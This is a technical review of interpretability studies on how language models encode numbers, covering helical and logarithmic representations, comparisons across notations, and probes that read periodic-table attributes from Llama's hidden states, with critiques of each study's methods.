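Adding angles takes more than a weighted sum of the two helices. The cosine of the total is

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

which contains products. Attention can bring the two helices together at the last token, but the feedforward networks would have to supply something equivalent to the multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the feedforward networks in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J take in the helices for $a$ and $b$ and produce one for $a + b$. They could not isolate how. Small networks trained on similar problems have solved them by more than one method, so the identity above is a conjecture about GPT-J.

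The evidence that GPT-J uses the helix at all is stronger. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the hidden state at that number with an approximation of the state for the right number, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer for each approximation.

| What replaced the hidden state | Rise in the correct answer's score |
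|---|---|
| The actual hidden state of the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| Nine main directions from PCA | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix keeps 86 per cent of the full effect, and nearly all of that comes from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

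Other tasks depend on more than the helix. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix produced a rise of 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the nine main directions and 7.86 for the actual hidden state. For division by 5 with the remainder dropped, where knowing a number's rough size is often enough to get the answer, the polynomial did exactly as well as the helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J could be adding numbers by their positions on a line. They fitted a line to the vectors for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding those positions. This gave the right answer for less than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right for more than 80 per cent. The gap is less surprising given that an R² of 0.997 over that range still leaves a typical error of about 1.6.

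Their results were less clear for Llama-3.1-8B, where a helix for $a + b$ reproduced the last token's hidden state less well, and they suspect that the model uses a modified method. Later work found that Llama does use circular features for addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama's hidden states for the months form a circle with a period of twelve, but the model first adds 8 and 6 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's feedforward neurons, take part in every task they studied.

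The researchers could change the month that Llama named by moving the sum along all the circles at once. As with the digit edits, they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size. Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers only 36.3 per cent of a wider set of month questions correctly, and that further training on them sharpened the base-10 circles it already had.

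### Spacing by ratio

The helix experiments mostly cover numbers below 100. Over a wider range, the spacing between numbers looks logarithmic. *Number Representations in LLMs* samples numbers from 1 to 20 and from narrow bands around successive powers of ten. Each prompt shows a few numbers repeated across an equals sign, such as "12=12", and ends with a new number and an equals sign. The researchers took the hidden state at the final equals sign, kept the cases where the model then repeated the new number, and projected those hidden states onto one direction.

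They then compared the gaps between successive bands. On an evenly spaced line, each gap is ten times the one before, because the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the step from 10 to 100. On a logarithmic scale the gaps are equal, so their ratio is 1. The table gives the ratios they fitted with two methods of choosing the direction. PCA ignores the numbers' values, while partial least squares (PLS) finds a direction that varies with them. To control for length, they also tested random letter strings with about as many tokens as the numbers.

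| Model | PCA, numbers | PCA, letter strings | PLS, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 1.21 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 0.60 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 0.47 | 1.93 |

With PCA, every model's spacing is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. With PLS, the same models give ratios from 1.15 to almost 15. The researchers trust PCA more, because PLS is fitted to the values and will stretch the spacing to match them. That is reasonable, but the PCA direction accounts for only 31 to 60 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, and in LLaMA-3.1-8B it does not reliably put the numbers in order.

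The letter strings are a bigger problem because, in Pythia, they have almost the same ratio as the numbers (0.53 against 0.54) and lie in nearly as regular an order, though they have no numerical size. Each power of ten is one digit longer than the last, so a model that encoded only length would also produce equal gaps. The hidden state at the equals sign may also reflect the answer the model is about to output.

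Cacioli's single-author preprint handles length better. He put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity" and averaged each number's hidden states over the sentences. He then measured the distance between every pair, 325 in all, and compared the list with two predictions:

$$d_{\text{linear}} = |a - b| \qquad d_{\text{log}} = |\log a - \log b|$$

The numbers 100 and 1,000 are a hundred times as far apart as 1 and 10 on a linear scale, but the two pairs are equally far apart on a logarithmic scale.

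At the layers of Llama-3-8B where the pattern was clearest, the rank correlation with the measured distances was .93 to .96 for the logarithmic prediction and .51 to .69 for the linear one. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predicted and measured distances put the pairs in the same order. The logarithmic prediction fit better than the linear one at all 16 layers in the second half of both Llama and Mistral. It also fit better at every later layer of a Qwen model that Cacioli added afterwards, but its correlations there were lower, no higher than .79 at most of those layers.

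Word frequency is another possible explanation, since small numbers are more common in text. Cacioli therefore ran the same analysis on 26 nouns matched to the numbers by the probability the model assigned them. The distances between nouns had a rank correlation of only .04 to .17 with differences in frequency, and .41 to .66 with differences in meaning. Frequency alone evidently doesn't produce the pattern, but it may still explain why the pattern forms. In six million whole numbers from web text, Cacioli found that frequency falls roughly as a power of size, and an efficient code would then give small numbers more room. He didn't test this by training models on text with other number frequencies.

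Cacioli also argues that digit structure matters less than size, because log-magnitude accounted for far more of the variance in the distances than digit count did. But Levy and Geva's claim concerns which digits a number has, and digit count doesn't measure that. His 26 numbers could hardly reveal that kind of structure, because 16 of them end in 0 and so share one position on each of the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. He had planned to search for periodic patterns if the smooth curves fitted badly, but he never ran the search because they fitted well.

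The models also don't clearly use the logarithmic layout at the layers where it is strongest. When Cacioli pushed Llama's representations along the magnitude direction, the push had an effect on comparisons specific to that direction at layer 5, where the layout is weak, and hardly any at layer 23, where it is strongest. Even at layer 5, the model's choice shifted by only 2.8 percentage points on average. The contrast between layers nearly disappears in Mistral, where the push had 2.85 times the effect of random directions at an early layer and 2.29 times at a late one. The magnitude direction is also uncertain, because it came from a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to only 26 numbers, and such a probe fits perfectly at every layer.

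In one test, Mistral chose between two numbers written in digits with 50.0 per cent accuracy, no better than chance, while Llama scored 99.9 per cent. But both models scored above 97 per cent on the digit comparisons that Cacioli used for his first set of interventions. Mistral's low score probably has more to do with the format of the question than with an inability to use the layout of its number representations.

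### Numbers as strings

Models also process many numbers as strings of characters. For example, 911 can be a quantity or a telephone number. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) compares several models' similarity ratings for pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 with the numbers' distance on a logarithmic scale and with their Levenshtein edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another.

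Edit distance and numerical distance can differ sharply. Turning 199 into 200 takes three edits, although the values are almost equal, while turning 199 into 999, which is about five times as large, takes only one. A combination of the two measures fit the models' ratings, and the researchers found a similar combination in the models' internal vectors. Context that made clear how to treat the digits reduced the influence of edit distance but did not remove it.

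Cacioli believes that his controls for digit count, tokenisation and frequency separate closeness in size from similarity in spelling. But none of them measures edit distance, and 300 is one edit away from 200, 500 and 700, so some of the apparent closeness in size among his numbers could be similarity in spelling.

### How the three patterns fit in one vector

Zhu and colleagues' probes predict a logarithm, so their results do not conflict with logarithmic spacing. Cacioli, however, attributes a linear encoding to them and presents his own result as resolving the conflict. He suggests that both findings are right because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

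The straight trend in GPT-J does need an explanation, and short stretches can't provide it. On a logarithmic scale, half of the distance from 1 to 100 lies between 1 and 10, so the curve is far from straight over that range. GPT-J is a different model from the ones Cacioli tested, and the two may simply differ. It is also possible for one hidden state to contain a linear trend, a logarithmic scale and a digit circle, as an invented example with four coordinates shows:

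$$h(x) = \left(\frac{x}{1000},\ 3\log_{10} x,\ \cos\frac{2\pi x}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{10}\right)$$

| Number | Hidden state | Distance to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.001, 0, 0.81, 0.59) | 3.06 |
| 10 | (0.01, 3, 1, 0) | 3.00 |
| 100 | (0.1, 6, 1, 0) | 3.13 |
| 1,000 | (1, 9, 1, 0) | |

The distances are almost equal, so an analysis like Cacioli's would find logarithmic spacing. PCA would too, because the second coordinate varies most. A linear probe for the value would recover the number exactly from the first coordinate, and a circular probe would recover the last digit from the remaining two coordinates.

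A little noise makes the example more realistic. If every coordinate is off by about 0.01, the value probe is off by about 10. It almost never gives the right number, yet its R² over the whole range is still above 0.99. The logarithmic reading is off by about 0.8 per cent, and the angle of the last digit by about half a degree, far too little to change the digit. The same vector therefore gives a rough size and an exact last digit, as the probing studies report.

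Experiments that edit hidden states suggest that models rely on some of these parts more than others. Addition depends mainly on the circles, at least in GPT-J and on small numbers. The evidence that models use a logarithmic scale is weaker and consists of small effects on how they compare numbers.

The helix and the logarithmic scale imply different distances between neighbouring numbers. On Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, every step from one number to the next has the same length. In the four-coordinate example, the step from 1 to 2 has a length of 1.09 and the step from 81 to 82 has a length of 0.62. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that distances in GPT-J grow more slowly than the difference between the numbers. This could reflect either logarithmic compression or a circle of period 100, because the straight-line distance between two points on a circle grows more and more slowly as they move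 apart. The numbers Cacioli used can't distinguish the helix from the logarithmic scale, because the only consecutive ones are 1 to 10.

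## Comparing numbers written in two notations

In ordinary digits, numbers of similar size often have similar spellings, so it is hard to tell which similarity a model relies on. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, separated size from spelling with questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They trained probes on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the probes were far more accurate than the models' own answers.

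### Same size, different spelling

A model can compare 570 and 580 without representing the size of either. Both have three digits, so it only has to find the first digit that differs, much as we put words in alphabetical order. Yuchi and colleagues report 100 per cent accuracy when both numbers were in the same notation. (Levy and Geva's figures for Llama 3 8B were a little lower.)

In scientific notation, a number's spelling is a poor guide to its size. For example, 5.7 × 10² equals 570 but looks quite different from it, while changing one character to get 5.7 × 10³ makes the number ten times larger. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* found that models represent numbers partly as strings and partly as quantities, and this mixture is therefore less useful here. Unfamiliar notation may also cause errors. *1,729 vs. 1729* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues) found that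 accuracy drops substantially when the same problems use less common scripts or formats.

Yuchi and colleagues generated 1,400 pairs of numbers for each length from 2 to 9 digits and converted one number in each pair, chosen at random, to scientific notation. They used 8,000 of the 11,200 questions for training and 1,600 for the final test. This procedure suggests that both numbers in a pair have the same length, so a model could probably take a shortcut by ignoring the exponent and comparing digits from the left. For example, to compare 5.7 × 10² with 580, it could skip the decimal point and compare 5, 7 with 5, 8, 0.

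### Reading both notations with one probe

The magnitude probes use the hidden state at a number's last token to predict log₂ of the number, the same target as in Zhu and colleagues' study. A probe trained on Mistral-7B's hidden states for both notations reached an R² above 0.998 on new questions, with a median relative error of about 2.3 per cent.

As in the addition problems, the length of the number can account for most of that R². With eight equally common lengths, a predictor that uses only the length scores about 0.988. In scientific notation the exponent determines the length, and the exponent is the last token, which is where the probe is applied. But length alone is not enough to reach a median error of 2.3 per cent.

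The probe did much worse on real text. Yuchi and colleagues ran whole arXiv papers through the model and probed 5,000 numbers that had a decimal point or were in scientific notation. R² fell to 0.51, and the median error rose to 19.06 per cent. They suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different parts of the hidden state. They also attribute the earlier median error of 2.3 per cent to probes overfitting to one prompt format. R² depends on how widely the numbers vary, so the two R² values are not directly comparable, but the rise in median error is large.

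### When a probe moves to the other notation

A magnitude probe trained only on ordinary notation scored an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on ordinary notation. Because the numbers cover eight powers of ten, even a probe with an R² of 0.56 is typically off by a factor of more than 30.

This doesn't settle whether the two notations share a magnitude direction, though it looks like evidence against one. Two hypothetical models show why. Let $m$ be a number's log-magnitude, measured from the average. The first model keeps the two notations apart. The second does too, but it also has a coordinate that holds $m$ in both. We train a probe on ordinary notation only, with a slight penalty.

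| | Separate model | Partly shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, ordinary notation | $(m, 0)$ | $(m, m, 0)$ |
| Hidden state, scientific notation | $(0, m)$ | $(m, 0, m)$ |
| Probe's weights | $(1, 0)$ | $(½, ½, 0)$ |
| Prediction for scientific notation | 0 | $m/2$ |
| R² on scientific notation | 0 | 0.75 |

The second model has a shared direction, but the probe splits its weight between that direction and one that works only for ordinary notation, because both fit the training data equally well. Yuchi and colleagues explain their result similarly, calling the probes "underdetermined". A probe trained on both notations would read $m$ without error in either model, so the R² above 0.998 that Yuchi and colleagues report proves only that one weighted sum can serve both notations, not that a shared direction exists.

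The exponent may be another reason for the failure. A probe trained on scientific notation can score well by recognising the last token, which is the exponent, but the last digit of an ordinary number is almost unrelated to its size.

The failure could just be poor calibration. A probe that overestimated every number in scientific notation by a factor of about 34 would rank them perfectly and still have an R² of 0.56. The correlation between predicted and actual values would reveal this, but Yuchi and colleagues report only R² for the transferred probes.

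A direction can also fail to transfer between two formats because they encode numbers in the same arrangement but rotated. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied sums given to Gemma4-12B as text or as an image. In each format, 22 directions in the hidden state controlled the answer, so that swapping the coordinates along them swapped the answer. Using one format's directions in the other recovered only 53.2 per cent of the effect on average. Applying a single rotation and rescaling to the changes first raised recovery to 91.4 per cent on new problems, while a random rotation failed.

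In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) describe a similar pattern for digits and number words, which occupy separate regions but keep the same order. Their evidence for this is weaker because it is mainly a two-dimensional plot of the numbers 1 to 9. Juan and colleagues' test would be a good way to compare ordinary and scientific notation.

### Probes against answers

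Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict which number was larger from the hidden state at the last token of the question. The table gives the accuracy of the classifier and of the models' answers, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Comparison probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.62 | 57.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.38 | 64.19 |
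| Llama-2-7B | 98.44 | 50.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.81 | 55.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.44 | 50.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.50 | 53.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.88 | 70.00 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose hidden states are not public, answered 94.19 per cent of the questions correctly. The open models' answers also became less accurate as the numbers got longer, but their probes did not.

The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 8,000 labelled questions, while the model was given one worked example. The two columns also come from different prompts, because the probed prompts left out the example. Yuchi and colleagues closed most of the gap by training the models on the same 8,000 questions, which raised their average accuracy from 57.33 to 91.61 per cent, against 96.4 per cent for the probes.

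Some of the wrong answers had little to do with the sizes of the numbers. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, which explains their scores of about 50 per cent. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the worked example, Llama-2 always chose the new position of the example's correct answer. With up to five examples, in which the correct answer alternated between positions, this bias disappeared in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2, and every model's accuracy improved.

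A model with such a habit may still have the right comparison in its output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered YES every time, although only half did. Yet the difference between its scores for YES and NO ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a probe. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Giving the model four worked examples shifted the scores and had about the same effect.

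If Llama-2's preference for one position works like this, the right answer still influences the output scores, but a constant preference outweighs it. Yuchi and colleagues don't report those scores, which would test this. But the preference can't be the whole explanation, because even with five examples the small models stayed near chance on numbers within about 7 per cent of each other.

### Numbers that are close together

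Another way to compare two numbers is to apply the magnitude probe to each and see which reading is higher. In every model, accuracy fell when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was at chance when they differed by less than about 15 per cent.

Over such a wide range of numbers, even an R² of 0.998 allows a typical error of 0.34 in log₂, or a factor of about 1.27. If the errors for two numbers are independent, normally distributed and of that size, the probe orders the numbers correctly 98 per cent of the time when one is twice the other, 66 per cent when they differ by 15 per cent, and 52 per cent when they are 5.7 × 10² and 580.

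The median error of 2.3 per cent is harder to reconcile with the failure. If every reading were that accurate, the probe would compare most pairs correctly even when the two numbers differed by less than 15 per cent. The probe may read one notation much more accurately than the other. The median error could then be low even if every pair contained one poorly read number. Yuchi and colleagues also ran these comparisons on a version of the data with extra decimal digits.

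The comparison probe also had more trouble with close numbers, but in four of the seven models it did much better than the magnitude probe. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, about 16 per cent of pairs differ by less than 15 per cent, and a method that guessed on all those pairs could score no more than 92 per cent overall. All seven comparison probes scored higher than that, which suggests that they did better than guessing on close numbers.

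Comparing two numbers doesn't require their precise sizes. Placing 5.7 × 10² below 580 only requires the information that 7 is less than 8 in the tens place. The training target matters too, since a classifier has to be right near the boundary, while a magnitude probe minimises error over the whole range. To separate these explanations, Yuchi and colleagues trained a third probe to predict log₂(*a*/*b*) from the last token. It did better than two separate readings in every model, and about as well as the classifier in three. In the other four, the classifier was clearly better on close numbers, and Yuchi and colleagues presume that these models do compare the numbers.

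That inference needs some caution, because a linear probe can do a comparison by itself:

$$\log_2 \frac{a}{b} = \log_2 a - \log_2 b$$

The right side is a weighted sum, so if the last token contains both magnitudes, a probe can subtract one from the other even if the model never does. The same problem arose with addition in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, where probes could find the first digit of the correct sum even when the model got it wrong. Small neural-network probes could read the digits of both inputs at layer 5 with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but probes found the sum reliably only in much deeper layers, so they were probably not doing the addition themselves. In Yuchi and colleagues' data, comparisons also become readable in later layers than magnitudes. But Yuchi and colleagues read the magnitudes at the numbers' own tokens, so the model may only need the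 extra layers to bring both magnitudes to the last token.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found a case where a linear probe could be ahead of the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to name the larger of two numbers. One attention head copies the size of the first number to the second number's position, and the hidden state there becomes

$$h = v_1 f_1(a) + v_2 f_2(b)$$

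where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are fixed directions and each $f$ is a possibly curved function of one number. A straight line in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ already separates the pairs in which *a* is larger from the rest. Only afterwards do neurons in the same layer and the next one carry out the comparison, first over small ranges of numbers and then over all of them. A probe placed before those neurons would give the right answer before the model had worked it out.

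Hindupur and colleagues also moved the hidden states within this plane, which changed the model's answer in the predicted way. When they pasted activations from a question about 60 and 10 into the model as it compared 3 and 10, it answered 3. So the edit changed which position the model chose without transferring the number 60.

### Training a model with the probe's loss

Yuchi and colleagues tried to show cause by fine-tuning the models in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the error on the answer text. The other version adds the error of a comparison probe attached nine-tenths of the way through the layers:

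$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$$

The added term rewards hidden states that let a linear probe decode the correct comparison. The table shows the percentage of the models' answers that were correct after training.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the probe's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.69 | 89.69 | +3.00 |
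| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.06 | 95.19 | +11.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.44 | 94.56 | +0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.44 | 95.81 | −0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.69 | 99.31 | +3.62 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.75 | 90.25 | +2.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.19 | 99.00 | +2.81 |
| Average | 91.61 | 94.83 | +3.22 |

The abstract describes the 3.22-point gain as an improvement "over base models", but it is the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Almost half of the total gain comes from one model. Llama-3.1 got 10 fewer questions right out of 1,600 and Llama-2 got two more right, and both changes could easily be chance.

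The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the extra loss improves answers in most of these models. Yuchi and colleagues also conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. But the probe is trained to predict which number is larger, and the answer depends on the same comparison. The extra loss may therefore help simply by giving the model more training on that comparison, whether or not the answer depends on the direction the probe reads. Training with arbitrary probe labels, as in a control task, would at least show whether an extra loss helps regardless of what its labels mean.

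Adding the magnitude probe's loss brought no improvement. Yuchi and colleagues suspect that the models already encoded magnitude well enough on these questions. The gain came from training the comparison, so the abstract's claim about improving "internal magnitude representations" is doubtful.

As further evidence, they report a strong correlation across the seven models between how well probes work in the first three layers and how well the models answer. They speculate that early representations are more useful because later layers can still build on them. The correlation only weakly supports that idea, since there are only seven models and two of them scored about 50 per cent because of a bias towards one position.

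Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they never edited a hidden state while a model was answering. The direct test would push the state along the comparison probe's direction and check whether the model's answer switches from 580 to 5.7 × 10². Hindupur and colleagues made similar edits, but only on two-digit numbers in ordinary notation, with different first digits.

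## Reading element attributes from the Llama models

In the experiments on addition and comparison, the prompt contained the digits of the numbers that the researchers probed for. The prompt "The atomic number of Mg is" contains no digits, so the model has to recall 12 from its training. A probe that finds 12 in the hidden state can't be relying on digits in the prompt, although it may only be detecting that the element is magnesium. Lei and Cooper used prompts like this to find out at which layers an element's attributes become readable, and whether the model represents them as quantities or as separate labels.

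### Fifty elements in twenty-two phrasings

Lei and Cooper wrote 11 continuation templates and 11 question templates. The model should complete a continuation such as "Mg's atomic number is" with the value straight away, but it usually begins its answer to a question such as "Which value represents Mg's atomic number?" with a word like "The". They filled the templates with one attribute at a time and each of the first fifty elements, hydrogen to tin. They saved the last token's hidden state at every layer of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

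Linear support vector regression predicts the five numerical attributes: atomic number, atomic mass, group, period and electronegativity. Group and period also work as labels, so linear support vector machines classify elements by group, period and category. Every score comes from five-fold cross-validation. If the folds split phrasings of the same element between the training and test sets, a probe could score higher by memorising elements.

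Lei and Cooper left out the heavier elements because Llama 7B's mistakes about them would confuse the results. If a model had stored a wrong atomic number for platinum, a probe could read that number accurately and still be scored as wrong. The results therefore apply only to elements that the models recall reliably. The remaining sample is also uneven. Period 1 has two elements and period 4 has eighteen, periods 6 and 7 are absent, and each of groups 3 to 12 has only two members.

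Other publications add little independent evidence. *Do Llamas See the Periodic Table in 3D?* presents the same work under another title, with nearly the same abstract. *Latent Crystallographic Microscope* tests whether language models recognise file formats for crystal structures and can extract properties from them, but it studies crystals rather than the attributes of single elements.

### Clusters by phrasing, then by element

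Lei and Cooper first plotted the hidden states from the atomic number prompts in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together in the plot. They made plots for layers 1, 50 and 80 of Llama 3.1 70B, each with 550 points, one for every combination of element and continuation template.

At layer 1 the points cluster by template, so "The atomic number of Mg is" lies near the same sentence about other elements. At layer 50 they cluster by element, with all 11 phrasings for magnesium close together. Chemically similar elements are also near each other at this layer, although the prompts are only about atomic number. The elements still cluster at layer 80, but more loosely.

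Some of the plots also seem to have an overall shape, with atomic numbers along a rough line at layer 80 and groups in a rough cycle at layer 50. But Lei and Cooper use the plots only to suggest hypotheses, because t-SNE often distorts the distances between clusters and its output depends on its settings. Describing the clusters at layer 80 also involves judgement. In the article, Lei and Cooper give group and category as examples of attributes whose clusters become less coherent there, while in the earlier preprint they gave group and period.

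### Why the regression scores stay below 1

The regression probes test the same idea with numbers. Lei and Cooper plot R² against depth for each attribute, next to a random baseline, but describe the results in words instead of listing a value for each attribute. R² is high in the middle layers, though below 1, and is sometimes higher there than in the final layers.

In the preprint, Lei and Cooper argue that no linear probe could score 1, even in a model that answered perfectly. They used the output matrix to estimate the final hidden state that would produce each of the tokens "1" to "50", then fitted a linear formula to predict the numbers from these fifty vectors. The formula scored 0.98, which they take as a ceiling for the probes.

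The ceiling is less certain than they suggest. An unpenalised formula with thousands of weights can normally match any fifty values exactly, so a score of 0.98 must depend partly on how they fitted or tested the formula, which they mention as one possible cause. The vectors also represent only the output tokens, while a real hidden state can contain information about more than the next token.

The same calculation is more useful for interpreting the final layers. It implies that a probe would score about the same on a hidden state that encoded only the next token, so high scores near the end of the model are little evidence of how it stores the elements.

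A weighted sum recovers the values from these vectors well, although the vectors are not evenly spaced. The vector for 10 lies closer to the one for 40 than to the one for 21.

The upcoming token is a weaker explanation for the probe's predictions in the middle layers. Lei and Cooper gave Llama 3 8B the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is" and applied the output matrix to the hidden state at every layer, a technique called the logit lens. Simple tokens such as "and" entered the fifty most probable at fairly early layers, but "12" did so only much later. They also tried the tuned lens, which first applies a trained correction to each layer's hidden state, and again the correct number ranked highly only in the later layers. A probe can predict the number well before the model is ready to output it, although the middle layers could still hold the answer in a form that neither lens can detect.

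### Groups in the right order but hard to separate

Regression and classification give different results in the middle layers. Classification by category works about as well there as in the final layers, or better, at least for clearly distinct classes such as metals and non-metals. Classification by group and period is much less accurate. The table gives Lei and Cooper's approximate accuracies and three figures calculated from the make-up of the first fifty elements.

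| | Group | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the final layers | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| Accuracy in the middle layers | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |
| Accuracy from always choosing the most common label | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| R² of the middle layers' labels if every error is off by one | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| R² of the middle layers' labels if errors fall at random | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Accuracy is higher for period than for group, but the period result is less impressive because the sample has only five periods. A probe that always answered "period 4" would be right for 36 per cent of the elements.

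The last two rows show how one hidden state can support good regression and poor classification. Suppose a probe gets the group wrong for 40 per cent of the elements, always by one column. Accuracy counts each of these as a complete error. R² is based on squared distances, and one column is small compared with a range of 18, so the score is still 0.99. If the wrong labels were scattered across the periodic table, accuracy would be the same but R² would fall sharply.

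Lei and Cooper used a confusion matrix, a grid of true labels against predicted labels, to examine the errors at layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. Most errors were close to the diagonal, where correct predictions lie. Lei and Cooper conclude from this that the middle layers encode the numerical order of the labels but blur the boundaries between them, and that later layers sharpen the boundaries.

The errors are good evidence of some order among the elements, but that order may not be by group. Of the 49 pairs of elements with consecutive atomic numbers in the sample, 42 are in adjacent groups, so a probe that confused elements with neighbouring atomic numbers would also make mostly near-diagonal errors for group. Errors at the row breaks would distinguish the two explanations, because elements such as neon and sodium have consecutive atomic numbers but are in distant groups.

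The classifier itself may also cause some of the low accuracy. Suppose a model stored group as an exact position $x$ on a single line. A row of weights trained by itself to pick out group 9 would fail, because a weighted sum can only rise or fall along a line, while group 9 is in the middle. If the rows work together, they can succeed by giving group $k$ the score

$$s_k = kx - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-k)^2}{2}$$

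The first term on the right is the same for every group, so the group nearest to $x$ gets the highest score. Standard software for support vector machines offers both kinds of training. A low score can therefore mean that the groups overlap or that the classifier was poorly suited to labels arranged along a line.

The accuracy of about 1.0 in the final layers is close to guaranteed, because the model's output matrix is itself a linear classifier with one set of weights for each token. Llama 3 has a separate token for every group number from 1 to 18, so if it answers the prompts correctly, its output weights must separate the groups in its last hidden state. Lei and Cooper also connect the sharper boundaries to the need to produce a single token.

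The results for Llama 2 7B support this connection. This model splits 12 into two tokens, so elements in group 12 and group 1 have the same first output token. Its accuracy for group was below 0.4, compared with more than 0.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, although regression for group worked about equally well in both models.

### Questions weaken the readout in late layers

If the late layers are organised around the next token, an attribute should become harder to read there when the next token is a filler word. The question templates test this prediction. Lei and Cooper trained regression probes on both kinds of prompt and computed the difference at each layer:

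$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{continuation}} - R^2_{\text{question}}$$

Over the last 40 per cent of the layers, the gap grew significantly with depth in 12 of the 15 combinations of five attributes and three models. They measured the trend with the Mann–Kendall τ, which is the share of all pairs of layers in which the deeper layer has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller one. The median τ was 0.55, so in a typical combination the deeper layer had the larger gap in about 78 per cent of pairs.

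The number of significant trends may be too high. The standard Mann–Kendall test treats the layers as independent observations, but each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores. This similarity can make a slow drift look more reliable than it is. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with the evidence from the output matrix and from Llama 2 7B.

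A low score for questions also doesn't mean that the model has lost the fact, because the probe reads only the last token of the question. When the model has written "The atomic number of Mg is" and must produce the value, it can still attend to "Mg" and "atomic number".

Lei and Cooper also cite the model's attention as support, describing it as focused on the relevant fact in the middle layers and spread over a wider context in later ones. The preprint gives details for Llama 3 8B, where they averaged the attention from the final "is" to every other token across fifty elements and prompts about group and period. In the middle layers, more of this attention went to the words for the element and the attribute.

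But they also report that attention entropy was higher in the middle layers and lower in most of the later ones. Entropy is highest when attention is spread evenly, so this result is evidence against their description. Both could be true if the late layers put most of their attention on one uninformative token and spread the rest over the others. The attention data are therefore weak evidence for a shift from facts to language.

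### Attributes that the prompt doesn't name

The plots from layer 50 suggested that a prompt about atomic number also activates information about an element's chemical family. To test this, Lei and Cooper kept the probe's target the same and changed what the prompt asked for. The table shows the three conditions with group as the target.

| Condition | Example | Hidden state used |
|---|---|---|
| Target attribute named | "Mg's group is" | last token |
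| Another attribute named | "Mg's atomic number is" | last token |
| No attribute named yet | "Mg" | the element's token |

They trained separate probes for each condition. For the prompts that named another attribute, they chose six pairs of attributes with no direct linear relationship, which ruled out pairs such as atomic number and atomic mass. Atomic number and group meet this criterion because their correlation across the first fifty elements is −0.04.

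The probes could read group and the other targets in all three conditions, but the ranking of the conditions changed with depth. In the early layers, the probes did best when no attribute had appeared. Lei and Cooper explain that the probe is reading the element's own token in that case, while in the other conditions the information still has to reach the end of the sentence.

About halfway through the models' layers, prompts that named another attribute gave higher scores than the element's token alone. This surprised Lei and Cooper, who had expected the wrong attribute to mislead the models. Beyond 60 per cent of the depth, the scores followed the order they had expected, highest when the prompt named the target attribute, lower when it named none, and lowest when it named another. The gap between naming the target and naming another attribute widened towards the last layers in 14 of 15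 tests, with a median τ of 0.77.

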